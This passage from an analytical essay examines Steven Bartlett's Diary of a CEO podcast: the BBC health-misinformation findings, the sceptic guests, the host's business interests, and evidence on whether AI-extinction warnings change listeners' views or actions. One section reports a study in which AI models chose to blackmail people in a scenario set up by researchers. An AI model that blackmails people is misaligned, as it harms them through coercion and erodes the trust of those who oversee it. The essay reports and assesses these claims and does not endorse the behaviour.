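The most thorough outside check of Bartlett's interviewing covers his health episodes. For the BBC's *Steven Bartlett sharing harmful health misinformation in Diary of CEO podcast* (December 2024), World Service journalists reviewed 23 health-related episodes released between April and November that year and identified 15 that contained potentially harmful claims. They checked the claims with four experts: a cancer researcher, a specialist in public confidence in healthcare, a diabetes adviser to the NHS, and a surgeon.

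The 15 episodes contained an average of 14 harmful claims each. The journalists counted a claim as harmful if it went against extensive scientific evidence and following it could damage someone's health. They had chosen the episodes for containing such claims, so the average doesn't apply to all the show's health interviews. If the other eight had none, the average for the 23 would still be about nine.

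One guest, Thomas Seyfried, promoted a low-carbohydrate, high-fat diet as a treatment for cancer. He compared modern treatments to medieval cures and suggested that radiotherapy and chemotherapy add only a month or two to patients' lives. Bartlett didn't react. Cancer survival in the UK has doubled in 50 years, and the cancer researcher David Grimes warned that patients who restrict their diet during treatment could become very ill. Seyfried told the BBC that he stood by what he had said.

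Another guest, the doctor Aseem Malhotra, called the Covid vaccine a "net negative for society", although the World Health Organization's analysis shows that it saved many lives. Bartlett defended the interview at the end of the episode, saying he wanted to present some of the other side because "the truth is usually somewhere in the middle". He also pointed out that people had once reacted just as badly to the suffragettes and Martin Luther King. But people have also reacted badly to many ideas that were wrong, so a hostile reception is little evidence either way.

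The BBC also reported that the YouTube channel's monthly views had grown from nine million to 15 million since the show began to focus on health. That growth gave the producers a reason to make more health interviews, whether or not the interviews caused it.

Flight Studio, Bartlett's production company, replied that it offers guests freedom of expression and researches them thoroughly. It described the show as an open-minded, long-form conversation with a range of people, including some the team disagrees with. It also told the BBC that the investigation covered a "limited proportion" of nearly 400 guests. The 15 episodes are indeed only about 4% of 400, but the journalists were investigating health interviews and had looked at eight months of them. Interviews on other subjects have no bearing on whether the medical advice was safe.

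### What the investigation implies for the AI interviews

The AI episodes have the same host, format and production company as the health episodes, and Bartlett leaves many claims unchallenged in them too. The title of Malhotra's episode included "We've Been Lied To About Medication!", and the producers reused the wording for Russell's interview, whose title ends with "We've Been Lied To About AI!"

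The BBC's figures can't be applied to the AI episodes, though. Seyfried contradicted the great majority of cancer specialists on a question that clinical trials can answer. Hinton, Bengio and Russell are leading scientists in the field they were discussing, and many of their colleagues share at least some of their worry. Most of their central claims are forecasts, and a fact-checker can't mark a forecast for 2035 as false. The possible harm also differs. A patient who gives up chemotherapy may die within months, while someone who takes Gawdat's advice about having children or Hinton's about training as a plumber has longer to reconsider.

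A host could also test the limits of a guest's expertise. Hinton is an authority on neural networks, but on company law or the job market he is closer to an intelligent amateur, and he made mistakes about both. Bartlett asked him about paralegals and inequality in the same tone as he asked how networks learn, so listeners had to notice for themselves when Hinton was speaking outside his field.

Bartlett's idea that the truth lies in the middle doesn't work any better for AI than it did for vaccines. The midpoint between a 1% and a 99% chance of extinction is 50%, and no evidence supports that number. A host can help more by asking each guest what would change their mind.

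Bartlett's gentle style does little harm when the guest is careful. Hinton volunteered that his estimate of the risk was a gut feeling, and he said when he had no inside information. But if a guest is more confident or less exact, nobody tells listeners how uncertain the claims are.

### Why no regulator checks the claims

Ofcom, the British media regulator, sets accuracy and impartiality rules for television and radio, but not for podcasts. The BBC therefore made clear that Bartlett had broken no broadcasting rules. A radio station that aired Hinton's interview would be responsible for its content under Ofcom's code. On YouTube or Spotify, the interview only has to comply with the platform's rules and the general law, including defamation law.

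British regulators can act if a podcast fails to label an advertisement, but not if a guest gets the facts about cancer or AI wrong. In 2022 the Advertising Standards Authority took action over a promotion on Bartlett's show for Huel, a meal-replacement company, because it wasn't clearly labelled as an advertisement. Two years later it banned Facebook advertisements in which Bartlett promoted Huel and the nutrition company Zoe without disclosing that he had invested in them.

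Extending Ofcom's rules to podcasts might not change the AI episodes much. Ofcom couldn't rule on the probability of extinction, and broadcasters can often meet the impartiality rules over a series of programmes instead of in every interview. Bartlett could then answer a complaint about the Yampolskiy interview by pointing to a later one with a sceptic.

### Sceptics and company leaders

He did interview a skeptic in August 2026, on The Diary of a CEO's *The Man Who Calls BS On AI*. The guest was Ed Zitron, a British writer and podcaster who runs a public relations firm and thinks the AI industry is a bubble. The interview lasts almost two and a half hours, and the producers titled it as dramatically as any of the warnings, calling AI "The World's Greatest SCAM". According to the description, Zitron believes that superintelligence is a myth sold by tech billionaires and that AI won't take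 people's jobs, whatever chief executives promise.

His argument is mainly about money. In Shortform's *The Man Who Calls BS On AI* (2026), a written summary of the episode, he says Microsoft, Amazon and Google fund OpenAI and Anthropic, which spend the money on computing from those same three companies. He puts the industry's total revenue at little more than $100 billion, against more than a trillion dollars committed to data centres and chips. He also thinks subscribers get far more computing than they pay for, and that OpenAI will run out of money by 2027. If it does, he expects technology shares to crash and many Americans' retirement savings to fall with them.

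Zitron's worry about circular funding is reasonable, and his deadline for OpenAI hasn't passed. He thinks Anthropic is deeply unprofitable too but, according to Shortform, accepts that it has a sounder business than OpenAI and is growing faster. His technical claims are much weaker. Shortform reports his view that language models are advanced pattern matchers that don't reason and are mainly good for writing, summarising and helping with code. That is very hard to reconcile with systems that prove theorems mathematicians couldn't. A financial crash also wouldn't make the technology harmless, just as the dot-com crash didn't get rid of the internet.

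Judging by the chapter headings, Bartlett challenged Zitron more than he challenged the guests who gave warnings. He asked whether it matters who made something if the result is the same, compared AI's mistakes with human ones, and questioned whether Zitron really thought AI hadn't transformed how people work. One chapter of the episode covers how technology executives would reply, and the next covers what would change Zitron's mind. Harris's chapter list has no heading like either of these. Bartlett probably didn't intend a double standard. He could check Zitron's claims against his own daily use of AI, but he has no experience of superintelligence that would help him judge Hinton's.

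Bartlett also asked Zitron whether AI systems are already blackmailing people, a claim that Harris and Bengio had brought to the show nine months earlier. According to Shortform's summary, Zitron replied that such stories come from deliberate, controlled prompts. He was right that researchers had set up the situation, though nobody had told the models to choose blackmail. The question was useful because it let listeners hear one guest examine another's evidence, though it would have been more useful if Harris had been there too.

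Other sceptics appeared on the show in 2026. In May Scott Galloway, a marketing professor, argued that the AI "job apocalypse" is just marketing hype, according to the episode description of The Diary Of A CEO's *Scott Galloway* (2026). He also thinks AI is making the rich richer and leaving ordinary people anxious. Eighteen days later the show re-released an episode with Yampolskiy on whether AI will take all the jobs. In the autumn Mark Cuban made his case against AI doom.

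None of these three is a computer scientist, and they mostly doubt how much AI can do or how many jobs it will take. LeCun, by contrast, thinks people can keep even very capable machines obedient. Bartlett's listeners heard about that view from Hinton, who disagrees with it. LeCun's view is the most direct challenge to the extinction argument because it doesn't depend on AI progress stalling.

Few company leaders have come on to defend the industry. Suleyman and Schmidt had both run large technology businesses, but they came to talk about dangers. In 2025 Bartlett hosted a debate on AI agents with the biologist Bret Weinstein, the entrepreneur Daniel Priestley and Amjad Masad, who runs the programming company Replit. During the debate, an agent ordered drinks to the studio. Bartlett told Hinton that both the agent and building software with Replit had been "amazing and terrifying at the same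 time".

Guests interviewed separately don't have to answer each other immediately, as they would in a debate, so the audience has to weigh their claims against each other. In July 2026, Kokotajlo said superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade. In August, Zitron said it was a myth. Both men were confident, and neither had to address the other's evidence.

### How Bartlett makes money

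In April 2024 Bartlett told *The Times* that he expected the podcast to make £20 million that year, mainly from advertising. Listeners can also pay £1.99 a month for an ad-free version. In October 2025 his holding company, Steven.com, raised an eight-figure sum from investors, and he kept more than 90% of the shares. If the investors paid at least $10 million, they valued the company at more than $100 million.

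Bartlett's listeners can profit too, because the description of Harris's interview on The Diary Of A CEO includes a link that gives them points for every person they refer and prizes as the points add up. Harris wanted as many people as possible to hear his warning, so the scheme served his purpose as well as Bartlett's. But someone who gets the link from a friend can't tell whether the friend sent it out of worry about AI or to collect points.

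The BBC was concerned that Bartlett's investments might influence which guests he chose. He had stakes in Huel and Zoe, and the founders of both had been on the show. Cécile Simmons, who researches disinformation at a think tank, told the BBC that financial interests in wellness companies give him another incentive to cover health.

There is less evidence of this in the AI episodes. The sponsors of Harris's interview were ExpressVPN, Intuit (accounting software) and Bon Charge (wellness products). Zitron's were Fiverr (a marketplace for freelancers) and Saily (mobile data for travellers). None of the five is among Bartlett's well-known investments. Bartlett became a co-owner of the drinks company Ketone-IQ two months before Harris's interview came out, but it didn't sponsor that episode.

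The investment most clearly connected to the subject is Stan, which helps people set up online businesses. Bartlett became a co-owner in May 2025, a month before he released Hinton's interview. Listeners who have just heard that office jobs are disappearing may well want to start a business, so Bartlett could benefit from their fear even when Stan isn't sponsoring the episode.

Bartlett also uses AI to make programmes. In August 2025, two months after Hinton told him that a trained model might get quite good at his job, he launched *100 CEOs*, an animated series narrated by an AI copy of his voice. Bartlett writes the first draft of each script and AI does the rest, according to *Steven Bartlett’s New Podcast Is Hosted By His AI Clone* (People of Color in Tech, 2025). His company used tools from the AI firms Runway, ElevenLabs and Wondercraft. He has since moved into children's entertainment.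 In *Bartlett’s AI show for kids adds yet more fuel to the ire* (*Independent*, 2026), Rosseinsky described talking vegetables walking through an AI-generated landscape behind a young version of Bartlett.

He also co-founded Flightcast, which distributes video podcasts and analyses their performance, as reported in Prolific North's *Steven Bartlett teams up with MrBeast engineer on new podcaster platform*. Other podcasters have more reason to pay for Flightcast as they get better at attracting viewers.

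Bartlett's interests don't all favour frightening people about AI. He earns money when people watch a warning, but he also saves money by using AI instead of paying animators and narrators. A strict international limit on AI development could make his new programmes harder to produce. Zitron's episode suggests that strong claims of any kind bring in advertising money, since a title calling AI a scam can attract as many clicks as one predicting the end of the world.

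### What the guests have to gain

Many of the guests had something to promote. Suleyman was running an AI company when he came on in September 2023, the month his book on AI was published. The producers named Russell's book in the description of his episode. Harris and Bengio run non-profits that need donations, and their influence depends on people taking the danger seriously. Zitron, one of the sceptics, was writing a book, and the description of his episode offered listeners $10 off the first year of his paid newsletter.

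Hinton had the least to gain, since he was retired and already had the money he wanted for his children. He also risked some of his reputation by warning about the technology that made him famous. According to the producers, Kokotajlo had been ready to lose $2 million to speak freely about OpenAI.

A financial interest in a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. A dentist makes money from fillings, but the patient may still have a cavity, and it makes sense to look at the tooth or ask a second dentist. Harris's need for donations is likewise a reason to read the blackmail study he described, since its results don't depend on who tells people about them.

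### Does fear of AI help the companies that build it?

Some critics think the warnings are a form of marketing. Cal Newport, a computer science professor at Georgetown University, argues this in Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026), a television interview broadcast in June. He uses the term "doom trolling" for AI companies telling customers that their own products could cause a catastrophe. He thinks it makes the technology seem so important that people ask fewer questions about revenue, and that it attracts engineers who want to work on something momentous. It might also lead to regulations that only large companies can afford to follow.

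A podcast guest can have the same effect without meaning to. An entrepreneur who hears that AI will soon do every office job may conclude that it is dangerous, but may also subscribe to an AI service, and an investor may buy shares. Gawdat's description of how few developers his own company needs could be used to advertise AI.

Newport found it suspicious that the message kept changing. He told Amanpour and Company that AI executives had spent months predicting the end of white-collar work, then backed away in the spring of 2026, around when OpenAI and Anthropic began talking to bankers about going public. After that, he said, they talked more about superintelligence and losing control. The timing fits his theory, but executives might also have changed their minds because the job losses weren't arriving.

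He doesn't think the companies have a grand plan. His main explanation is that people in Silicon Valley have talked like this among themselves for years and didn't realise how it would sound to everyone else. He says they "terrified the whole country" and turned the public against a technology that should have been exciting. If so, frightening people has been poor marketing. His interviewer, Hari Sreenivasan, added that after Anthropic warned how dangerous its Mythos model was, the American government said no foreign national could use it. Such a ban would lose Anthropic customers, which suggests the warning wasn't an advertisement.

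Hinton told The Diary Of A CEO almost the opposite, that money and power were behind Altman's reassurances. The advertisement Hinton had seen in the United States also argued against regulating AI, which would make little sense for the industry to pay for if it wanted to frighten politicians into writing rules. The theory also can't explain warnings from people who don't work for the companies. I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, when there was no AI industry to promote.

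Newport thinks AI leaders exaggerate the danger in public, whereas Bartlett told Harris that they talk about abundance in public and admit the danger only in private. Both could be right about different executives, or about the same ones at different times, since a company may want to sound powerful when it is hiring and safe when it is selling shares. By August 2026 Bartlett seems to have moved towards this view. According to Shortform, he told Zitron that AI leaders change their story to suit their interests.

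He then had reason to be suspicious of every story about AI, including Zitron's. One chapter of their interview is called "Could Your Narrative Be Helping AI Companies?" A sceptic can also be useful to the industry, because people who think AI is a scam have little reason to ask for laws against superintelligence.

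## Do the episodes move listeners to act?

Most of the guests who warned of extinction want governments to prevent it, and several asked listeners to help persuade governments to act. Experiments suggest that warnings like theirs make people slightly more worried about catastrophe. There is very little evidence that the episodes have led many listeners to protest, donate or write to a politician.

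### What the guests asked listeners to do

Harris asked for the most. In the transcript from The Singju Post (2025), he told listeners to vote only for politicians who make AI a "tier one issue" and to call for an agreement between the major powers. He also wanted laws that make companies test their systems and be open about them, and that stop AI companions from manipulating children. He said all this would take "a massive public movement".

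The producers put "We Need To Start Protesting!" in the episode's title, but the two men spent only a few sentences on protest. The transcript often mixes up the speakers, so it isn't clear which of them suggested it first. Neither named a date, a place or a group to join.

Most adult listeners can vote, but they need a candidate to vote for, and Harris and Bartlett agreed that politicians were hardly mentioning AI. American listeners had congressional elections within a year of the interview, while British listeners might have to wait until 2029 for a general election.

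Harris argued that people should use their political power soon because AI may take it away. Factory workers in the Industrial Revolution could demand better conditions because the factories needed them. If AI companies produced nearly all of a country's wealth, its government would need its people much less. This argument also gives listeners who doubt the extinction argument a reason to act. But work isn't the only source of political power. Politicians court pensioners, most of whom don't work, because they vote.

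Harris's first request was much easier. He asked listeners to send the video to the ten most powerful people they knew, and to ask each of them to do the same. Bartlett then offered prizes such as caps and diaries to the people who spread it fastest. If everyone complied, one listener's chain would reach a billion people in the ninth round. But a chain keeps growing only if more than one recipient in ten passes the video on. If one in twenty does, a chain reaches about 20 people on average before it dies out.

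Reaching one powerful person can still matter more than reaching many others. Harris gave the example of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which he said helped bring about arms control talks between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. About 100 million Americans watched it, but the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found only modest changes in viewers' political opinions. Reagan also saw it, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He had other reasons to negotiate, so it is hard to say how much the film influenced him.

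Hinton thought there was little that ordinary people could do except press their governments to make companies work on safety. When Bartlett asked for his message to world leaders, he recommended "highly regulated capitalism", according to The Singju Post. Almost any listener can write to a politician, but Hinton didn't say exactly what to ask for. He had been more specific in a 2024 article in *Science*, where he, Bengio, Russell and others called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. A letter asking for that share would be harder for a politician to answer with general reassurance.

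On The Diary Of A CEO, Russell compared the safety standard he wants for AI with the one for nuclear power, where operators must show that a serious accident is extremely unlikely. The American nuclear regulator aims to keep the risk of serious damage to a reactor's core below about 1 in 10,000 a year. The 25% chance of extinction that Russell attributed to Amodei is 2,500 times higher, although it isn't a yearly figure. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk by studying how its pumps and valves fail, but nobody knows how to estimate the risk from a superintelligence, so Russell's rule might amount to a ban until somebody does.

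The interview also covered a public statement from October 2025 that Russell, Hinton and Bengio had all signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that people can do it safely and strong public support for it. Signing the statement online takes about a minute and is open to anyone, which makes it the clearest and quickest action connected with any of these interviews, although one more signature makes very little difference.

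Kokotajlo had the most detailed plan but gave listeners the least to do. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, he and his co-authors propose international regulation, open research, and a citizen's dividend, which would give everyone a share of the wealth that AI creates. Only governments could carry out the plan. Rodriguez and Cox report that he also discussed the most likely alternatives, some of them disastrous. In an interview with Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, he explained why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. The plan could still help a listener who wants to write to a politician but doesn't know what to propose.

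The guests' requests aren't all consistent. In June 2025 Hinton told Bartlett that he didn't believe we would slow AI down, and four months later he signed a statement asking governments to stop part of it. He wasn't necessarily contradicting himself, since people often ask for things they don't expect to get. But a listener with time to write only one letter would have to choose between asking for safety research, a treaty and a ban.

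### What extinction warnings do to people's beliefs

Some critics worry that extinction warnings distract people from harm that AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation or treating some groups unfairly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

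The researchers assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in how dramatic the writing was.

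The table shows how the answers of people who read about extinction differed from those of people who read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so a few results were likely to look significant by chance. They corrected for this, and an asterisk marks the results that remained significant.

| Belief | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | Not measured | +0.25* |
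| AI could cause existential catastrophe | 1 to 10 | Not measured | Not measured | +0.31 |
| AI could cause present-day harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Present-day harms are likely | 1 to 10 | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present-day harms would have a large impact | 1 to 10 | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An increase of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in 100 moving up one point on the five-point scale while the rest stay where they were. That is a small effect, but it took only five headlines. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study supports the critics. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it didn't appear in the larger third study. In that study, all four groups thought AI was more likely to cause present-day harms than existential ones.

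These results don't rule out the possibility that extinction warnings distract governments from other AI issues. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends months on superintelligence has less time for facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding about individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

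Critics also say that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI by making it sound powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT made investors more interested in AI, and the faster development then made people more worried.

A two-hour interview could affect people much more than five headlines, because listeners get to know the guest and hear the reasons behind the warning. It could affect them less, because many people who choose to watch Hinton are already worried. The experiments can't settle this, and their effects may have faded within days. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants whether they supported a petition for responsible AI and whether they would sign it, which is closer to what Harris and Hinton wanted, but the main article doesn't give either result.

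Kirill Chmel, Eunji Kim, John Marshall and colleagues ran an experiment closer to how people follow a podcast. Between August and December 2024, they encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow progressive-minded creators on social media, and paid some of them to keep up with the videos. The paid participants moved towards the creators' political views. Creators who mostly made non-political videos had a larger effect per political video than those who specialised in politics, and participants trusted them more. Bartlett, who covers marriage as well as AI, may have the same advantage. But participants followed the creators for months, and changing an opinion is much easier than joining a protest.

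### Fear and the belief that you can act

Psychologists have studied fear appeals for decades, mostly in health campaigns. According to a model Kim Witte published in 1992, people who hear about a threat first judge whether it is serious and could affect them. If they think so, they judge whether anything would reduce it and whether they could do that themselves. Those who believe they can act tend to deal with the danger, while those who see no way to reduce it tend to deal with their fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

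In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled studies of fear appeals covering 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. On average, a fear appeal moved attitudes, intentions or behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, which would put a typical person who heard it ahead of about 61% of those who didn't. The effect was about twice as large when the message also told people they could do something effective. Fear appeals without such advice still worked a little, and the researchers found no circumstances in which they reliably backfired. This counts against the common belief that fear only paralyses people.

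Hinton describes a severe threat in his interview and very little that listeners can do about it, so Witte's model predicts that many of them would try not to think about it. Harris described almost the same problem to Bartlett, saying that people either don't face the situation or face it and feel powerless. He wanted them to take a "third position", accepting the danger but still believing they can change things. Bartlett replied that he usually ends up feeling there is nothing we can do. He said he often asks his guests on AI what somebody at home can do, but never gets to a clear first action. If the host can't name one after two years of these conversations, most of his listeners probably can't either.

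The health research may also make AI warnings look more effective than they are. A smoker can quit without anyone else's help and gets most of the benefit, while a listener's letter to a politician makes a difference only if thousands of other people write too. Climate change is a closer comparison. Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole reported in 2009 that frightening images of it got people's attention but often left them feeling that they couldn't do anything about it.

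Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better for one-off actions than for repeated ones. That suggests the guests were more likely to persuade listeners to sign the October statement than to spend their evenings building a movement.

Researchers have started to study anxiety about AI as well. Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang developed a questionnaire that covers several kinds, including anxiety about having to learn to use AI and about losing a job to it. Someone can get a high score without ever thinking about extinction. In 2024 Alkhalifah and colleagues asked 300 people about existential fears connected with AI, and more than nine in ten reported a fear of death. That is far higher than most polls of worry about AI would suggest, so the sample or the wording probably explains much of the result. They questioned people only once, so they couldn't show whether podcasts, news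 or anything else had caused the anxiety.

### Are people more worried than before?

Americans have become more worried about AI, but most of the change came before most of these interviews. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI's growing use in daily life. The share more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, then stayed about the same, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in June 2025. Pew finished the 2025 survey the day before Bartlett released Hinton's interview. Six of the show's twelve main interviews on the dangers of AI came out between then and the end of the year, so those six can't have caused the earlier rise.

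Gawdat's first warning came out during that rise, in June 2023. GPT-4, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and the one-sentence statement on extinction also came out during the rise, and millions of people had just tried ChatGPT. Nobody can use a national poll to separate the effect of one podcast from the effects of these other events.

People can also be more concerned than excited about AI without fearing extinction. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reviews earlier American surveys and finds that concern consistently outweighs excitement, but that many people feel both equally when given that option. When YouGov asked specifically about AI causing the end of the human race, 37% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned in March 2025, and 43% were by the summer. Listeners to The Diary of a CEO may have contributed to that increase, but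 YouGov didn't ask people what they listened to.

Podcasts reach enough people to matter. In 2025 about a third of American adults told Pew that they got news from podcasts at least sometimes. In an earlier Pew survey, 87% of listeners who heard news on podcasts expected it to be mostly accurate. More than a third of podcast listeners said they had tried a lifestyle change, such as a new diet, because of something they heard. These are self-reports, but they suggest that listeners act on advice when it is personal and easy to follow, which most of Harris's requests were not.

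Neither view counts nor growing worry about AI shows that podcasts changed anyone's mind. A critic writing about Bartlett's show in Mediaweek, an Australian trade publication, similarly said that views and retention don't measure what a programme gives back to society.

### How the 99% forecast spread

People who never play an episode may still hear about it in the news, usually in a much shorter form, as with Yampolskiy's forecast of 99% unemployment.

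*Fortune* reported the forecast along with his view that retraining wouldn't help. *Entrepreneur* repeated it for people who run businesses, and LADbible, a British entertainment and news site, took it to a younger audience. The number and the deadline fit easily into a headline, but there is usually no room for his assumption that AGI will arrive by 2027, the delay of about five years before robots catch up, or the exception for work that people want a human to do. Without these, the forecast sounds like a simple prediction about the next five years, even though it depends on several other forecasts.

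Stories about jobs also draw attention away from Yampolskiy's more serious warning, about extinction. Readers can compare these stories with their own lives, and editors can illustrate them with a list of occupations. Readers who see only these stories learn that they may need a new career, but not why he thinks people shouldn't build superintelligence at all.

Somebody who sees the 99% forecast in three news outlets may assume that three sets of journalists checked it, although all of them got it from the same man. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before. The press coverage is good evidence that the episode reached a wider public, but no evidence that the forecast is right or that anyone acted on it.

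### Protests, donations and Parliament

It is hard to find direct public evidence that listeners took political action, such as new members of a campaign group saying they came from the show, or a politician citing an episode. Bartlett told Harris that the response to his AI interviews had been "profound everywhere I go", but people who approach a podcaster in public are mostly fans. Harris saw signs of a growing movement in New York, where people had written on advertisements for an AI companion that AI is not inevitable. This shows that some people were angry about one product, but nothing connects it to the podcast.

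The protests have been small. In February 2026, three months after Harris's interview, PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns for a global pause in AI development, helped to organise a march past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in London. About 300 people took part, and the organisers called it the largest protest ever to focus only on the risks of AI. About half were from PauseAI and the rest from Pull the Plug, a group more concerned with the harm AI is already doing. If half a million people in Britain had heard Harris's interview, fewer than one in a thousand of them joined the march.

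Many listeners probably didn't know about the march or lived too far from London, so the low turnout doesn't show that they ignored Harris. PauseAI UK's protests are also growing. A year earlier, its largest had attracted fewer than 50 people. The organisers estimate that attendance doubles about every seven months, although a commenter on their report pointed out that this depends on counting the Pull the Plug marchers. The organisers expect progress in AI to bring in most of their new members, and they leave persuading the public to other organisations. They see their own job as giving people who are already worried something to do, which Bartlett said his interviews lacked.

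PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, which 2,000 listeners could have covered by giving £50 each. When it published its report, it had no funding beyond June 2026. But it had only just started asking for donations of its own, so listeners had had little chance to help.

Campaigners have helped get British politicians to take up the subject. PauseAI UK proposed the AI safety debate that MPs held in December 2025, sent every MP a briefing and drafted some of the speeches. According to Westminster Brief's *AI Safety*, the MP who opened the debate thanked two people from the group for their help. The House of Lords debated superintelligence the following month. Parallel Parliament (2026) records Lord Hunt describing a coalition of AI experts, industry leaders, citizens and organisations such as the campaign group ControlAI. He told the Lords that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind,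 had said the week before that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in. A minister would probably find Hassabis's statement harder to dismiss than an interview with a campaigner.

Yampolskiy has appeared before Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, where he was introduced as a professor with several books and more than 300 scholarly publications. He could have been invited because of that record even if he had never gone on a podcast.

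The show may still have had some influence. A committee's staff could have first heard of Yampolskiy on YouTube, and people who write to their MP after an episode may not mention the show. Bartlett's team is best placed to find out. The personal links in the description of Harris's interview let the producers count how many viewers each listener brought in. If they added a link for writing to a politician, they could also count how many people used it.
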